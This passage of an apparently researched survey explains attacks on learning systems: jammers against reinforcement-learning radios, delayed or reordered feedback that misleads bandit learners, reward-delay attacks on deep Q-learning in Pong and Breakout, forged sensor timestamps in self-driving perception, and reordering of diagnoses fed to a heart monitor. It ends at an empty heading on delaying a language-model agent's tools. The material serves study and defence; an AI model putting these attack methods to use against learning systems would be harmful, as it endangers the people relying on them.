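The learner had a large advantage because it received the jammer's forecast before every transmission and could calculate its exact risk on each channel. A real transmitter would have to estimate that forecast. Chen and Zhou show that the true risk would then exceed the limit by no more than the largest error in the estimated channel risks. They leave learned forecasts to future work.

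### When both sides learn

In *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), the user and the jammer both learn with neural networks. Two of 16 channels are good at any time, and after each time slot the good pair usually changes in a regular order. The user sees only the channel it chose. After 500,000 slots of training, it picked a good channel about 95% of the time, or more than 85% if it kept exploring in a tenth of slots.

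The jammer blocked one channel per slot and cut the exploring user's average success rate to 14%. Picking channels at random with no jammer would succeed 12.5% of the time, so the attack removed almost all the benefit of learning. Jamming at most 30% of the time still lowered success to 34.6%.

The attack worked partly because the user was a learner. When the jammer paused from time to time, the user's old strategy began to work again, so the user returned to it, although the jammer had already learned to predict it. The rewards during a pause showed how well the strategy worked without jamming, but not what would happen when the attack resumed.

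Wang and colleagues tried three defences against a jammer with no limit on how often it could transmit:

| Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Vary the amount of randomness according to recent success | 39% |
| Switch between two strategies with few transitions in common | About 52% |
| Train a copy of the jammer and randomise when it predicts a hit | About 90% |

The first result depends on the user learning whether a jammed channel would otherwise have been good. Without that information, the success rate was about 30%. The third defence needs an accurate copy of the jammer, and the copy chose the same channel as the real jammer 82% of the time. Changing the size of the copy's network made little difference. But the real jammer used the kind of learning algorithm the defence assumed, and the paper did not test a jammer designed to mislead its copy.

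The two-strategy defence could also help identify an attack. Success fluctuated around 55% under jamming but fell almost to zero when the channels' natural pattern changed. A user can therefore try this defence first and retrain if success does not recover.

### Staying too quiet to be jammed

A jammer can also listen first and transmit only when it detects a signal. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulates a jammer whose detection threshold rises after it jams and falls after it stays silent. The transmitter's choice of power therefore affects the jammer's sensitivity in the next slot. The transmitter uses Q-learning to choose among 101 power levels, knowing only whether the jammer blocked its previous transmission.

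The learner learned to transmit just below the power that would trigger the jammer. Its total reward was 36,552, compared with 429 for a transmitter at full power. These totals equal average data rates of about 1.83 and 0.02 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth. When the jammer moved, the learner briefly lost reward and then found a new power level.

Full power is a very weak baseline because it triggers the jammer every time. With the same settings, a transmitter fixed at 19% of full power would never trigger the jammer and would collect a total reward of about 30,700, or 84% of the learner's. The learner's main achievement was finding a suitable power level without knowing the threshold, and raising its power when the jammer was harder to trigger.

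When the learner had two channels and could choose how densely to encode the data, its reward rose to 43,737. A transmitter that changed channel periodically but kept its other settings fixed received 22,195. Sagduyu and colleagues argue that learners trained as if the jammer did not react will fail against one that does. Their simulations support planning ahead only indirectly, because neither baseline was a learner trained that way.

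### When the victim has no time to learn

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, by Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), tests a learning jammer on three systems that can fall or crash: Pendulum, CartPole and Quadrotor2D (a drone simulated in two dimensions). The jammer attacks four controllers for each system. Three of the four were trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, but none of them learns during the attack. While the jammer blocks new commands, the motors continue with the last one received.

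Training rewarded the jammer for destabilising the system and penalised it for long jamming. It crashed all 12 combinations of system and controller in every test episode, with average jamming times of 0.32 to 1.24 seconds. One CartPole controller also failed in 31% of episodes without an attack, so the jammer's success against it is less impressive.

Learning helped the jammer most against Quadrotor2D's standard controller, which sends a new command every 0.04 seconds. The learned jammer needed 0.76 seconds on average to cause a crash. A simpler jammer, which jammed whenever the system was about to become less stable, caused a crash in only 58% of episodes and needed 2.07 seconds when it succeeded. Against two other Quadrotor2D controllers, regular bursts caused crashes with less jamming than the learned jammer used.

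Haroon and colleagues also use the physics of each system to derive the minimum number of intervals a jammer must block. If one blocked interval can multiply the distance from balance by at most G, that minimum is ln(V_crit/V₀) / (2 ln G), where V measures the square of the distance, V₀ is its starting value and V_crit is the value at which control may be lost. The formula, which uses a simplified linear model, gives nine intervals for Pendulum, three for CartPole and five for Quadrotor2D. A single burst from the start had to be much longer to crash at least 95% of episodes, lasting 30 intervals for Pendulum and CartPole and more than 80 for Quadrotor2D.

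An online learner in the controller's place would have little chance to adapt. The average attack on Quadrotor2D's standard controller lasted about 19 command intervals, and the jammer would block any better command the learner found in that time. A crash also breaks the condition that makes low policy regret possible, because the learner's earlier choices then affect every later round, as they would against an opponent with unlimited memory. The paper leaves the case in which the jammer and controller learn together to future work.

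### From simulation to radio

All the attack experiments in these studies were simulated, and Chen and Zhou list tests on software-controlled radios as future work. The Rennes trial showed a bandit learner working over the air, but the trial did not include a jammer.

The simulations give the learner information that would be harder to get in the field. Liu and colleagues' radar can extract the jammer's frequencies from each echo and calculate the effect of every alternative with a formula. Sagduyu and colleagues calculate signal strength from distance alone and hold it constant for a million slots at a time. Real signals fade and reflect, and other users interfere with them. A learner that observes only a missing acknowledgement could not tell whether fading, interference or jamming caused it, so it could not reliably learn how the jammer reacts.

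Training time is another problem. Sagduyu and colleagues' runs lasted four million slots, which would take more than an hour at 1,000 slots per second. A drone could train in a simulator before flying, but the success of its strategy would then depend on how closely the simulated jammer matched the real one. The learner AT-DPT lost most of its advantage over conventional algorithms when attackers adapted in ways its training had not covered, and the same could happen to the drone.

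Field tests would also have to measure how quickly a jammer can react. Random hopping protects a drone only if the jammer commits to a channel before detecting the current transmission. According to Liu and colleagues, modern jammers can identify a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds. A drone's packet may last thousands of times longer, so a jammer that could monitor all five channels at once would have time to find and block it.

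## How much does delayed feedback cost?

When each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, delay adds little to the learner's loss, because the increase is roughly a one-time amount. When rewards can change arbitrarily, the added loss grows with the length of the run. Most of the guarantees assume that whoever sets the delays cannot see the results first. An attacker who can see them may release bad results early and good results late, and theorists know much less about that case.

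### Counting the missing results

In the standard protocol, the learner picks an arm in round t and earns the reward immediately, but sees it only at the end of round t + d_t. The learner knows which round and arm each reward came from. Several rewards can arrive at once, and they can arrive out of order.

The drone fits this protocol only if the ground station reports the result of every slot, including failures, and the drone waits for each report instead of recording a late report as a failure.

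The learner doesn't know how late a result will be, but it can always count its outstanding results, the ones it is still waiting for. Adding up this count over all rounds gives the total delay D, because a result that is 50 rounds late is outstanding for 50 rounds. If every report reaches the drone 100 slots late, about 100 are outstanding at any time, and D over 10,000 slots is about 1,000,000.

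For the attacker, the same count is the number of reports in storage. An attacker with room for 100 reports could hold each one for 100 slots, or store the first 100 and keep them until the end. Both attacks use the same storage and have nearly the same D, but the guaranteed limits on the harm can differ by a factor of more than ten.

### Why the cost is additive for stochastic rewards

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that delay only adds a term to the regret of a stochastic bandit learner. They put a wrapper around an ordinary bandit algorithm:

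1. The wrapper keeps a queue of results for each arm.
2. If the algorithm picks an arm whose queue contains a result, the wrapper supplies that result and the algorithm makes its next choice without using up a round.
3. If the queue is empty, the learner plays the arm in every round until a result for it arrives.

The algorithm inside the wrapper runs as if there were no delay. It receives results out of order, but this makes no difference as long as the delays are independent of the results, because all results for an arm come from the same distribution. The only waste is the extra plays in step 3. The number of extra plays of an arm cannot exceed the largest number of results outstanding for that arm at any time.

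UCB1 also works without the wrapper. If it calculates its averages and bonuses from the results that have arrived, the delay adds at most each arm's gap times that arm's largest number of outstanding results, summed over the arms, to the regret bound. The drone's four gaps add up to 1.4, so a delay of 100 slots adds at most 140 packets to a bound of about 950, and still at most 140 over a million slots. If the delays are random with an average of 100 slots and no upper limit, the expected peak number of outstanding results over 10,000 slots is still at most about 180.

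A few extreme delays do little harm here. Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin (2022), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, give the example of a first result that arrives T rounds late while all the others are on time, so the learner never waits for more than one result at a time. The two attacks with room for 100 reports therefore have the same bound when rewards are stochastic.

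Some loss is unavoidable because the drone receives no reports during its first 100 slots. It can only guess, which loses about 28 more packets than using the best channel. The limit for UCB1 is five times higher because the algorithm is deterministic and can repeat a poor choice until the first report arrives. In the worst case, it does this on each inferior channel in turn.

### Why arbitrary rewards make delay more expensive

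The queues stop working when rewards can follow any sequence, because a result from one round may predict the next poorly. Joulani and colleagues' method instead runs several copies of the algorithm. While one copy waits for the result of its choice, another makes the next choice. A constant delay of d rounds requires d + 1 copies, and each learns only from the rounds it plays. If the algorithm's ordinary regret grows as √T, using the copies multiplies it by √(d + 1). For a delay of 100 slots, Exp3's bound rises from 746 to about 7,500.

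A single copy of Exp3 that updates whenever a result arrives can do much better. Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, proved a regret bound of order √((KT + D) ln K) for delays that vary from round to round. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, improved this to

√(KT) + √(D ln K).

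For the drone, leaving out constants, the first term is about 224, and the second is about 1,270 when D is 1,000,000. Over a million slots with the same delay of 100, the second term grows to about 12,700, while the extra regret with stochastic rewards stays at or below 140.

A simple example shows that the delay term reflects a real difficulty. If the drone's 10,000 slots are divided into 100 blocks of 100, and each channel's reward is constant within a block, then with a delay of 100 slots the drone must make all its choices in a block before any result from that block arrives. In effect, it plays 100 rounds with 100 packets at stake in each.

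Even a learner that sees the results of all K arms after every round must lose about √(N ln K) over N rounds in the worst case. The drone therefore loses about 100 × √(100 × ln 5), or 1,270 packets. For a delay of d, the same calculation gives d × √((T/d) ln K) = √(dT ln K), or √(D ln K) with D = dT.

The guarantee is much weaker in short runs because of its constants. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (György and Joulani, 2020) gives a bound for Exp3 that, with the best fixed step size, comes to about 2,600 packets over 10,000 slots. The drone would lose 2,800 by choosing channels at random. Over a million slots, the bound is about 26,000 packets, while random choice would lose 280,000.

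These results also rely on each report being labelled with its round. Thune and colleagues compare this setting with a harder one, in which the learner receives only combined results and cannot tell which rounds they came from. Regret is then of order √(dKT ln K), where d is the longest delay, so the number of arms multiplies the effect of delay. For the drone this is about 2,840, compared with about 1,490 for the two terms above. An attacker who removes the labels as well as delaying the reports could therefore do considerably more harm.

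### Skipping very late results

D can greatly overstate the harm from a few extreme delays. György and Joulani consider a run in which the first result stays missing until the end and every other result arrives on time. D is then about T, which gives the drone a delay term of about 127 packets, although only one packet's report is missing.

A learner with many results outstanding has to change its probabilities in smaller steps, because a batch of updates based on old choices may arrive at once. If it sets the step size by the longest delay, one extreme delay slows its learning in every round. The first algorithm that Thune and colleagues analysed had this weakness, so a single delay of order T made its regret bound linear in T.

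Their remedy was to ignore the results of a set S of very late rounds. A reward lies between 0 and 1, so each ignored round adds at most 1 to the regret. The delay term becomes

|S| + √(D_rest ln K),

where |S| is the number of skipped rounds and D_rest is the total delay of the others. The two attacks with room for 100 reports now look very different. The table leaves out constants and the √(KT) term.

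| Attack | Total delay D | Delay term without skipping | Delay term with the best choice of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report arrives 100 slots late | About 1,000,000 | 1,270 | 1,270 |
| The first 100 reports arrive at the end | About 1,000,000 | 1,270 | 100 |

Skipping doesn't help against the steady delay, because the drone would have to skip nearly every result. Against the second attack, skipping removes all of D but adds 100 to the regret bound. In a similar example from Thune and colleagues, √(KT/ln K) results are held until the end, which would be about 176 for the drone. Skipping them reduces the growth of the regret bound from T^¾ to √T.

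By the same formula, an attacker with a limited D has to spread it over enough results to get the full effect. If the attacker delays m results equally, the delay term is the smaller of m and √(D ln K), so with a D of 1,000,000 the attacker has to delay at least 1,270 results. Masoudian and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order as the skipping bound, so in general no algorithm can improve on the skipping bound by more than a constant factor.

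The learner still has to decide which results to skip. Thune and colleagues' method skips any result whose delay exceeds a threshold, but to set that threshold the learner must know T and D, or know each delay when it acts. A laboratory might quote a turnaround time in advance, but an attacker would not disclose the delay.

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm needs no advance notice because it uses the count of outstanding results. It keeps a running total of that count, and stops counting a result once it has been missing for more than √(running total / ln K) rounds. When the total reaches 1,000,000, this limit is about 790 slots for the drone, so the algorithm would still count a report that is 100 slots late but not one that had been missing for most of the flight. Skipping a result only stops it from reducing the step size, and the algorithm can still learn from the result if it arrives.

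### One algorithm for both kinds of reward

A designer may not know whether rewards will be stochastic or adversarial. Masoudian and colleagues modified Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm to give a guarantee in both cases, but it must be given the longest delay in advance. Its extra loss is also high when rewards are stochastic. For a constant delay of 100, the extra loss is about 1,070 packets for the drone, ignoring constant factors, although only about 28 are unavoidable.

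*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) closed most of this gap. For stochastic rewards, its delay term is the peak number of outstanding results times the average gap times ln K, or about 45 packets for the drone. For adversarial rewards, regret is of order √(KT) + √D up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible.

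The algorithm starts by treating rewards as stochastic. It plays the promising arms equally often and the others less and less, but never drops them, because an adversarial arm might improve later. If an arm starts to look better, the algorithm plays it more often again. If it finds enough evidence that the rewards don't come from fixed distributions, it switches permanently to an algorithm for adversarial rewards.

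Late results complicate these checks because the learner may have chosen the arm with a different probability from the one it uses now. The algorithm stores such results and uses them if it returns to the earlier probability.

The improvement is mainly theoretical for short runs. One of the checks triggers a switch when the estimated regret exceeds 272√(KT ln T) plus an allowance for delay. With five arms, that threshold is higher than T, the number of rounds, until T reaches about 5.8 million. This check could therefore never trigger a switch during the drone's 10,000 slots, though the other checks might.

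### Delay aimed at particular arms

In the adversarial bounds above, the delay in a given round is the same whichever arm the learner plays. An attacker who can tell the drone's channels apart could delay reports from only one of them.

When rewards are stochastic, a learner can waste rounds on other arms while it waits for delayed feedback. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) describes how random sampling makes this worse. If the learner picks an arm only one time in ten and an attacker delays 100 of that arm's results, the learner needs about 1,000 rounds to replace them.

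The algorithm first plays each arm a set number of times. It then replays an arm only as often as needed to replace its missing results, and repeats this if the replacements are late too. If at most σ results are outstanding at any time, delay adds regret of order σ ln σ, or about 460 before constants when σ is 100. This guarantee holds even if the attacker reacts to the learner's past choices and targets particular arms, as long as the delays don't depend on the rewards. According to the paper, it was the first such guarantee for arm-dependent delays chosen by an attacker, even in ordinary bandits.

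*Nonstochastic Bandits and Experts with Arm-Dependent Delays* (Van der Hoeven and Cesa-Bianchi, 2021) studied the harder case in which the rewards are also adversarial, so an attacker can coordinate the delays with the rewards. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) points out that delay in that setting multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. Skipping may not be available as a defence either, since the 2021 paper said it was unclear how to apply the existing methods when delays depend on the arm.

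### When good news arrives late

Suppose the attacker passes on the first channel's failures immediately but holds each success for 1,000 slots. Every report is true and correctly labelled, so the corruption budget C is zero, and all the reports eventually arrive. But the reports received so far are a biased sample. At first the drone receives only failures from its best channel, so UCB1 soon moves to another.

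When the successes arrive, they correct the first channel's average. By then, the drone may have spent hundreds of slots elsewhere, losing 0.2 of a packet per slot if it was on the second channel. The attacker can delay the next successes too, but the genuine results in the drone's records make each repetition less effective.

Waiting for a fixed share of the reports does not remove the bias, because the missing ones are still disproportionately successes. Lancewicki and colleagues' cautious learner allows for this by assuming the worst about every missing result. Its regret bound therefore adds the time it takes for all but a small share of each arm's results to arrive, which for the drone means 95% of each channel's reports.

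A learner can wait for far fewer results if delay is independent of reward, because the early results are then a fair sample. The 2026 paper on linear bandits gives a bound for this case, which also covers separate arms:

√(nT ln(KT) / q) + the time by which a share q of each arm's results has arrived.

Here n is the number of values that describe each option, and q can be whatever share gives the lowest total. If an attacker picked 40% of the drone's reports without regard to their content and held them until the end, the bound could use the 60% that arrived on time. The first term would rise by about 29%, and the second would be zero. An attacker who selects reports by their content can make the cautious learner's bound include the full delay by holding only slightly more than 5% of a channel's reports.

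#### When the delay is itself the reward

Sometimes the length of a delay is useful information. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* gives the example of a network that tries to send packets by the fastest route. The learner's loss is the time until an acknowledgement arrives, so if a packet is still unacknowledged after 50 slots, the learner knows the loss is at least 50. It can begin to reject slow routes before their acknowledgements arrive.

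Suppose three routes always take 10, 50 and 100 slots. The best route produces its first results after 10 slots, and the learner can soon stop using the others. Learning is harder when a longer delay is better, as when a website wants visitors to stay on a page. Pages that hold visitors for 50 and 100 slots look the same to the learner for the first 50 slots.

The paper proves that the extra regret is of the order of the best arm's average delay when delay is a loss, and of the second-longest average delay when delay is a reward. When delays depend on rewards less predictably, the extra regret can be as large as the longest possible delay. These improvements require that no one tampers with the timing. An attacker who holds back acknowledgements from the fastest route makes it look slow, which has the same effect as a false reward.

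### When options share information

In a linear bandit, each result also helps the learner estimate the rewards of other options. This normally speeds up learning, but it can make missing results more harmful. Before the 2026 paper, the best bound had a delay term of n^{3/2} times the average delay, where n is the number of values describing each option. With n = 10 and an average delay of 100, this term is about 3,160, before constants and logarithms.

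Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour showed that the delay term need not depend on n if delays are independent of rewards. The term is then on the order of the largest average delay of any option, which is 100 in this example. If delays depend on rewards, the term grows by a factor of √n, to about 316. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid this factor, up to logarithmic factors.

The factor arises because missing results for one option distort the estimates for others. To keep the error in every estimate below about ε, the learner can leave out only a share ε/√n of the results, compared with about ε when the arms are separate. If ε is 0.1 and n is 10, it has to wait for about 97% of the results instead of 90%.

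With an average delay of 100 rounds, the slowest 10% of results could all be 1,000 rounds late, or the slowest 3.2% could be about 3,160 rounds late. By the time the learner is waiting for these results, it has rejected the worst options, so it loses only about 0.1 per round. The total loss is about 100 over 1,000 rounds for separate arms and 316 over 3,160 rounds for linear ones.

In linear bandits, the learner also no longer benefits when the delay is itself the loss. The paper constructs a case in which the best option responds immediately and every other option takes a long time. With enough options, the learner is unlikely to try the best one before results from the others arrive. Its extra regret is therefore on the order of the longest delay, even though the best option has no delay.

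#### Choices on a continuous scale

*Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (Liu, Chen and Huang, 2026) considers choices such as a radio's transmission power, where nearby settings have similar average rewards. For stochastic rewards, it analyses an algorithm that divides the range of settings into cells and tests a setting in each. The algorithm discards the poor cells, splits the rest into smaller ones and repeats.

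Without delay, regret grows roughly as T^((z+1)/(z+2)), where z, the zooming dimension, measures how quickly the number of cells needed to cover the nearly best settings grows as the cells shrink. Over 10,000 rounds, this term is 100 when z is 0, about 460 when z is 1 and 1,000 when z is 2, ignoring constants and logarithms. Delay adds a separate term of about √D, which doesn't depend on z and is 1,000 when D is 1,000,000.

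For adversarial rewards, the delay term does depend on the square root of the number of dimensions of the whole range. The algorithm for that case must also be given D and z in advance.

An earlier bound for stochastic rewards used the longest delay instead of D. With z equal to 1 and a steady delay of 100, its delay term is about 1,030, close to the new bound's. But if 100 results arrive only at the end, the longest delay is nearly 10,000, and the old term rises to about 103,000 while the new one stays at about 1,000. The new bound may still overstate the harm from a few extreme delays, because it does not include skipping.

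### Learning without straying from a safe policy

Delay creates another problem for a learner that already has a trusted policy, such as a standard medical treatment. If an experiment goes badly, the learner may keep repeating it until the first results arrive. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) calls these unseen losses a "hidden debt".

Their algorithm mostly follows the trusted policy and mixes in a small share of choices from a learner. It increases that share only when there is enough evidence that the trusted policy is inferior. Regret against the best arm is of order √T + √D up to logarithmic factors, and regret against the trusted policy grows only with ln D. The trusted policy must choose every arm with probability at least δ, so that the learner gets information about all of them.

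The algorithm requires stronger evidence when more results may be missing. Its allowance for unseen results is about √(8D)/δ. With five channels, δ can be at most 0.2, so if D is 1,000,000, the allowance is at least 14,100 packets. The drone sends only 10,000, so it would almost certainly stay close to the trusted policy for the whole flight. The policy would protect the drone from bad experiments, but an attacker could use delay to stop it from improving.

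### Would an attacker follow the rules?

The table compares the assumptions that these guarantees make about delay.

| Work | How the delays arise | Can they depend on the arm? | Can they depend on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joulani and colleagues | Usually random | Yes, for stochastic rewards | No |
| Thune and colleagues; Zimmert and Seldin; Masoudian and colleagues | A schedule fixed in advance | No | The schedule cannot react to results |
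| György and Joulani | A schedule fixed in advance | No | The attacker may plan rewards and delays together, but cannot react |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues, 2025; Liu and colleagues; Hu and colleagues | A schedule fixed in advance | No | The schedule cannot react to results |
| Lancewicki and colleagues | Random | Yes | Yes |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues, 2024 | Random | Yes | Yes, the delay determines the reward or cost |
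| Schlisselberg and colleagues, 2026, first model | Random | Yes | Yes |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues, 2026, second model | An attacker who can react to the learner | Yes | No |

A real attacker on the drone's radio link might be able to read each report before deciding how long to hold it. The delay could then depend on the channel, the result and everything the drone had done so far. According to the 2026 paper, reward-dependent delays chosen by an attacker are unexplored, even for ordinary bandits.

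Lancewicki and colleagues' cautious approach suggests a partial answer when the true rewards are stochastic. The drone can count the reports missing from each channel, so it can allow for the worst case however the attacker chose them. Suppose the attacker can store at most 100 reports at once and fills the space with successes from the first channel. The drone has to use that channel more than 500 times before its pessimistic average for the channel exceeds the second channel's 0.6. By a rough calculation, the extra caution would add about 400 packets to the ordinary loss from learning.

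This protection depends on the storage limit. If the attacker could hold every success from the first channel until the end of the flight, the drone would be no better off than if the attacker had blocked them.

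## Can an attacker steer a system by timing alone?

In experiments, attackers who only delayed or reordered true information stopped some systems from learning and pushed others toward the attacker's chosen decision. One way to do this is to make a learner credit a true reward to the wrong action.

### True rewards, wrong actions

The guarantees for delayed feedback assume that every result carries a label showing which round and arm it came from. A learner without labels has to guess. It might match results to its choices in order of arrival, or credit each result to its latest choice, and an attacker can exploit either rule.

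Suppose the drone alternates between its first two channels for four slots. The first channel works both times and the second fails both times.

| Slot | Channel used | True result | Credited after a swap | Credited after a one-slot shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Second | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the swap, the drone matches reports to slots in order of arrival. The attacker holds the report from slot 1 until the report from slot 2 has arrived, then does the same with slots 3 and 4. In the shift, the drone credits each report to the channel it used most recently, and the attacker delays every report by one slot. Either way, the drone records the second channel as always working and the first as always failing.

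If the reports carried labels, the swap would do almost no harm, because the total delay D is only 2. Without labels, it has the same effect as forging all four reports, which would use 4 units of the corruption budget C.

The attack works because the drone keeps changing channels. If it stayed on one channel for a long time, most late reports would still be credited to the right channel. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) builds a learner on this idea. In each round, the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that have just arrived, without labels showing which arms they came from. It plays each remaining arm in long stretches and drops the arms that do badly. If the delays are random, with a known average and a known, moderate maximum, its worst-case regret is of the same order as with labelled rewards.

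Long stretches also help when rewards are adversarial, although the regret bound is still higher than with labels. In *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021) have the learner keep each arm for at least 2d + 1 rounds, where d is the longest possible delay, and learn only from the last d + 1, by which time every reward from the previous arm has arrived.

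Neither guarantee covers an attacker who reads each report before deciding when to release it, but long stretches on one channel should help against that attacker too. If the drone stays on a channel for 1,000 slots and the attacker can hold reports for at most eight slots, no more than eight successes can move into or out of that stretch. The channel's average therefore changes by at most 0.008, as long as the attacker cannot discard reports. Trying each of the four inferior channels for 1,000 slots would lose about 1,400 packets, which is a lot in 10,000 slots but little in a million.

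### Delayed rewards in two video games

Long stretches are harder to use in reinforcement learning, because each action changes the state and the best action may change with it. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies deep Q-learning, in which a neural network supplies the Q-learner's estimates. After every action, the learner stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state together. It treats the reward it has just received as the reward for that action.

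In one model of such an attack, the attacker has taken over the scheduler, the software that decides when each computation runs. A self-driving car's reward might depend on its distance from the centre of the lane, which the car calculates from camera images. A hostile scheduler can postpone that calculation without changing its result. The attacker can delay each reward by up to eight time steps and can read the learner's memory, but cannot alter the memory or the rewards.

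The attack has two versions. In the general version, the attacker can release stored rewards in any order or drop them. The order-preserving version assumes that the learner can detect rewards that arrive out of sequence, so the attacker can only delay or skip rewards.

An untargeted attacker wants the learner to play badly, while a targeted attacker wants it to take a particular action in certain states. In the tests, that action was to stay still in states where a well-trained player would move.

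The attacker is also a deep Q-learner. It cannot wait until training ends to find out how well its attack worked, so it uses a substitute reward at each step. For the untargeted attack, this reward is high when an update pushes the learner toward actions the learner had rated poorly. For the targeted attack, it is positive when an update moves the learner closer to the attacker's preferred policy.

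#### Even random delays stopped learning

The tests used the Atari games Pong and Breakout. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the worst possible score is −21. After training under the general untargeted attack, the learner scored close to −21 in Pong and close to 0 in Breakout. Learners trained normally did well at both games.

Releasing a stored reward at random and delaying every reward by exactly eight steps each did about as much damage as the learned attack. The random attack also lost some rewards, because the attacker had to discard any it had held too long. A constant delay loses almost none and keeps them in order, so its success is better evidence that wrong timing is enough to stop this learner.

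One possible explanation is that a reward eight steps late often arrives after play has restarted. In Pong, the screen then looks much the same whoever won the point, so the learner has little to connect the reward with. Raising the maximum delay from eight steps to 16 made only a slight difference. The scores of networks that had already learned to play also fell rapidly when they continued training with mistimed rewards.

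Targeted attacks required more planning. The learned attack made the learner stay still in the target states much more often than random or constant delays did, and its success rate rose during training. A simple rule also worked well. The attacker released the highest stored reward if the learner's preferred action in a target state was to stay still, and the lowest otherwise.

#### Why checking the order failed

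Under the order-preserving attack, the learner still scored about −20 in Pong and far below its normal level in Breakout. Here the learned attack did better than random shifts, and the difference grew during training. The targeted version also beat random shifts in both games.

By checking the order of rewards, a learner can tell that one came before another, but not which action earned it. The one-slot shift in the drone example would pass this check, although it reverses the ranking of the channels. To detect a shift, the learner would have to compare when each reward came with when the action was taken, which it could do with secure timestamps.

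The experiments covered only two games and one family of learning algorithms. The planned attacks also require the attacker to read the learner's memory, which is a demanding requirement, but random and constant delays do not. No direct replication or dedicated defence appears to have followed, so it is unclear whether other reinforcement learners would fail as badly.

Research on ordinary delays suggests a partial remedy. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) studies groups of learners whose actions take effect several steps late, which makes the resulting rewards late too. Each learner stores each observation and action until the matching reward arrives, then updates its estimates. This removed the extra difficulty caused by late rewards. The same method could correct for a constant eight-step delay if the learner knew its length, but an attacker could vary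 the delay.

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) presents a learner that handles varying delays in observations and actions. The learner sends a time-stamped packet containing several possible action sequences, one for each length of delay. When the packet arrives, the machine uses its own clock to work out the delay and pick the right sequence. It discards packets that are too late or out of order. The method had the highest average reward in all but one of the simulated movement tasks, some of which used delays recorded on real Wi-Fi networks. The tests did not include an attacker or delayed rewards.

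#### Forged timestamps

An attacker who can forge timestamps can also cause wrong pairings. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on a self-driving system that uses timestamps to pair camera images with LiDAR scans taken at about the same moment. If the attacker changes a scan's timestamp from 163 to 183 milliseconds, for example, the system may combine the scan with a later image. Both recordings are genuine, but they show the road at different times.

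Shahriar and colleagues found that pairing an image with a LiDAR scan one frame old reduced a standard measure of car-detection accuracy by up to 88.5%. Camera images three frames old reduced a tracking system's accuracy for cars by 73%. They also carried out the attack on a test network built from automotive hardware, and in a full driving simulation it caused collisions and needless braking. These perception systems do not learn while driving, so the harm comes from acting on false information about the road.

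### When order matters despite correct labels

Once all results have arrived, their order does not affect UCB1's averages. Order does affect a system that gives more weight to recent results or adjusts its settings a little after each one, so an attacker can influence such a system by changing the order of its feedback, even if every result carries the right label.

Earlier attacks on neural network training used this weakness. In *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020), several threads train an image classifier in parallel. The attacker pauses one thread early in training, when updates are large, and resumes it when the others are making only fine adjustments. The paused thread's outdated update could return a trained model to the accuracy it had before training. Another version raised the rate at which the model predicted a particular label from about 10% to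 as much as about 40%.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, changed only the order in which a model saw its training data. On a common image-recognition test, rearranging individual examples lowered the best accuracy from 90.5% to 26–31%. Rearranging whole batches lowered it only to about 78–80% and had almost no effect on a news-classification test. The models trained on a fixed dataset and did not learn while in use.

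The heart monitor in *ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) is a closer match to an online learner. A fixed classifier estimates the type of each heartbeat. The monitor then lists every plausible type, which can reveal abnormal beats that the classifier labeled normal. It keeps a threshold for each type and adjusts these thresholds when doctors' diagnoses arrive.

The attack concerns ventricular beats, a type of abnormal heartbeat. If a doctor confirms one that the monitor listed, the monitor lowers its ventricular threshold by 0.008. If the doctor confirms one that the monitor missed, the monitor raises the threshold by 0.072. A lower threshold makes the monitor less likely to list the next ventricular beat.

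The attacker picks a beat that the classifier gets wrong but whose correct type the monitor would normally still list. The attacker then reorders the 16 or 24 beats before it, moving each by at most four or eight places, depending on the setup. Moving correctly listed ventricular beats earlier and missed ones later makes the threshold too low when the chosen beat arrives. In one recording, the threshold fell from 0.959 to 0.880, roughly the effect of moving one miss later and one correct listing earlier, and the monitor then left the ventricular type off its list.

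On recordings not used to tune it, the attack succeeded on four of six chosen beats with one classifier and six of ten with another, while random reorderings succeeded 4.4% and 12.0% of the time. On a second dataset, the attack succeeded on five of 15 beats for each classifier, compared with about 5% for random reorderings. When beats could move at most four places instead of eight, the first result fell from four of six to one of six.

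These samples are small, and the attacker knew exactly how the monitor worked. Still, the large advantage over random orders fits the pattern in Pong and Breakout, where random timing could ruin learning but was poor at producing a particular mistake. The effect on the monitor is also temporary, because the postponed misses eventually raise the threshold again, but by then the monitor has missed the chosen beat.

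### Delaying a language-model agent's tools

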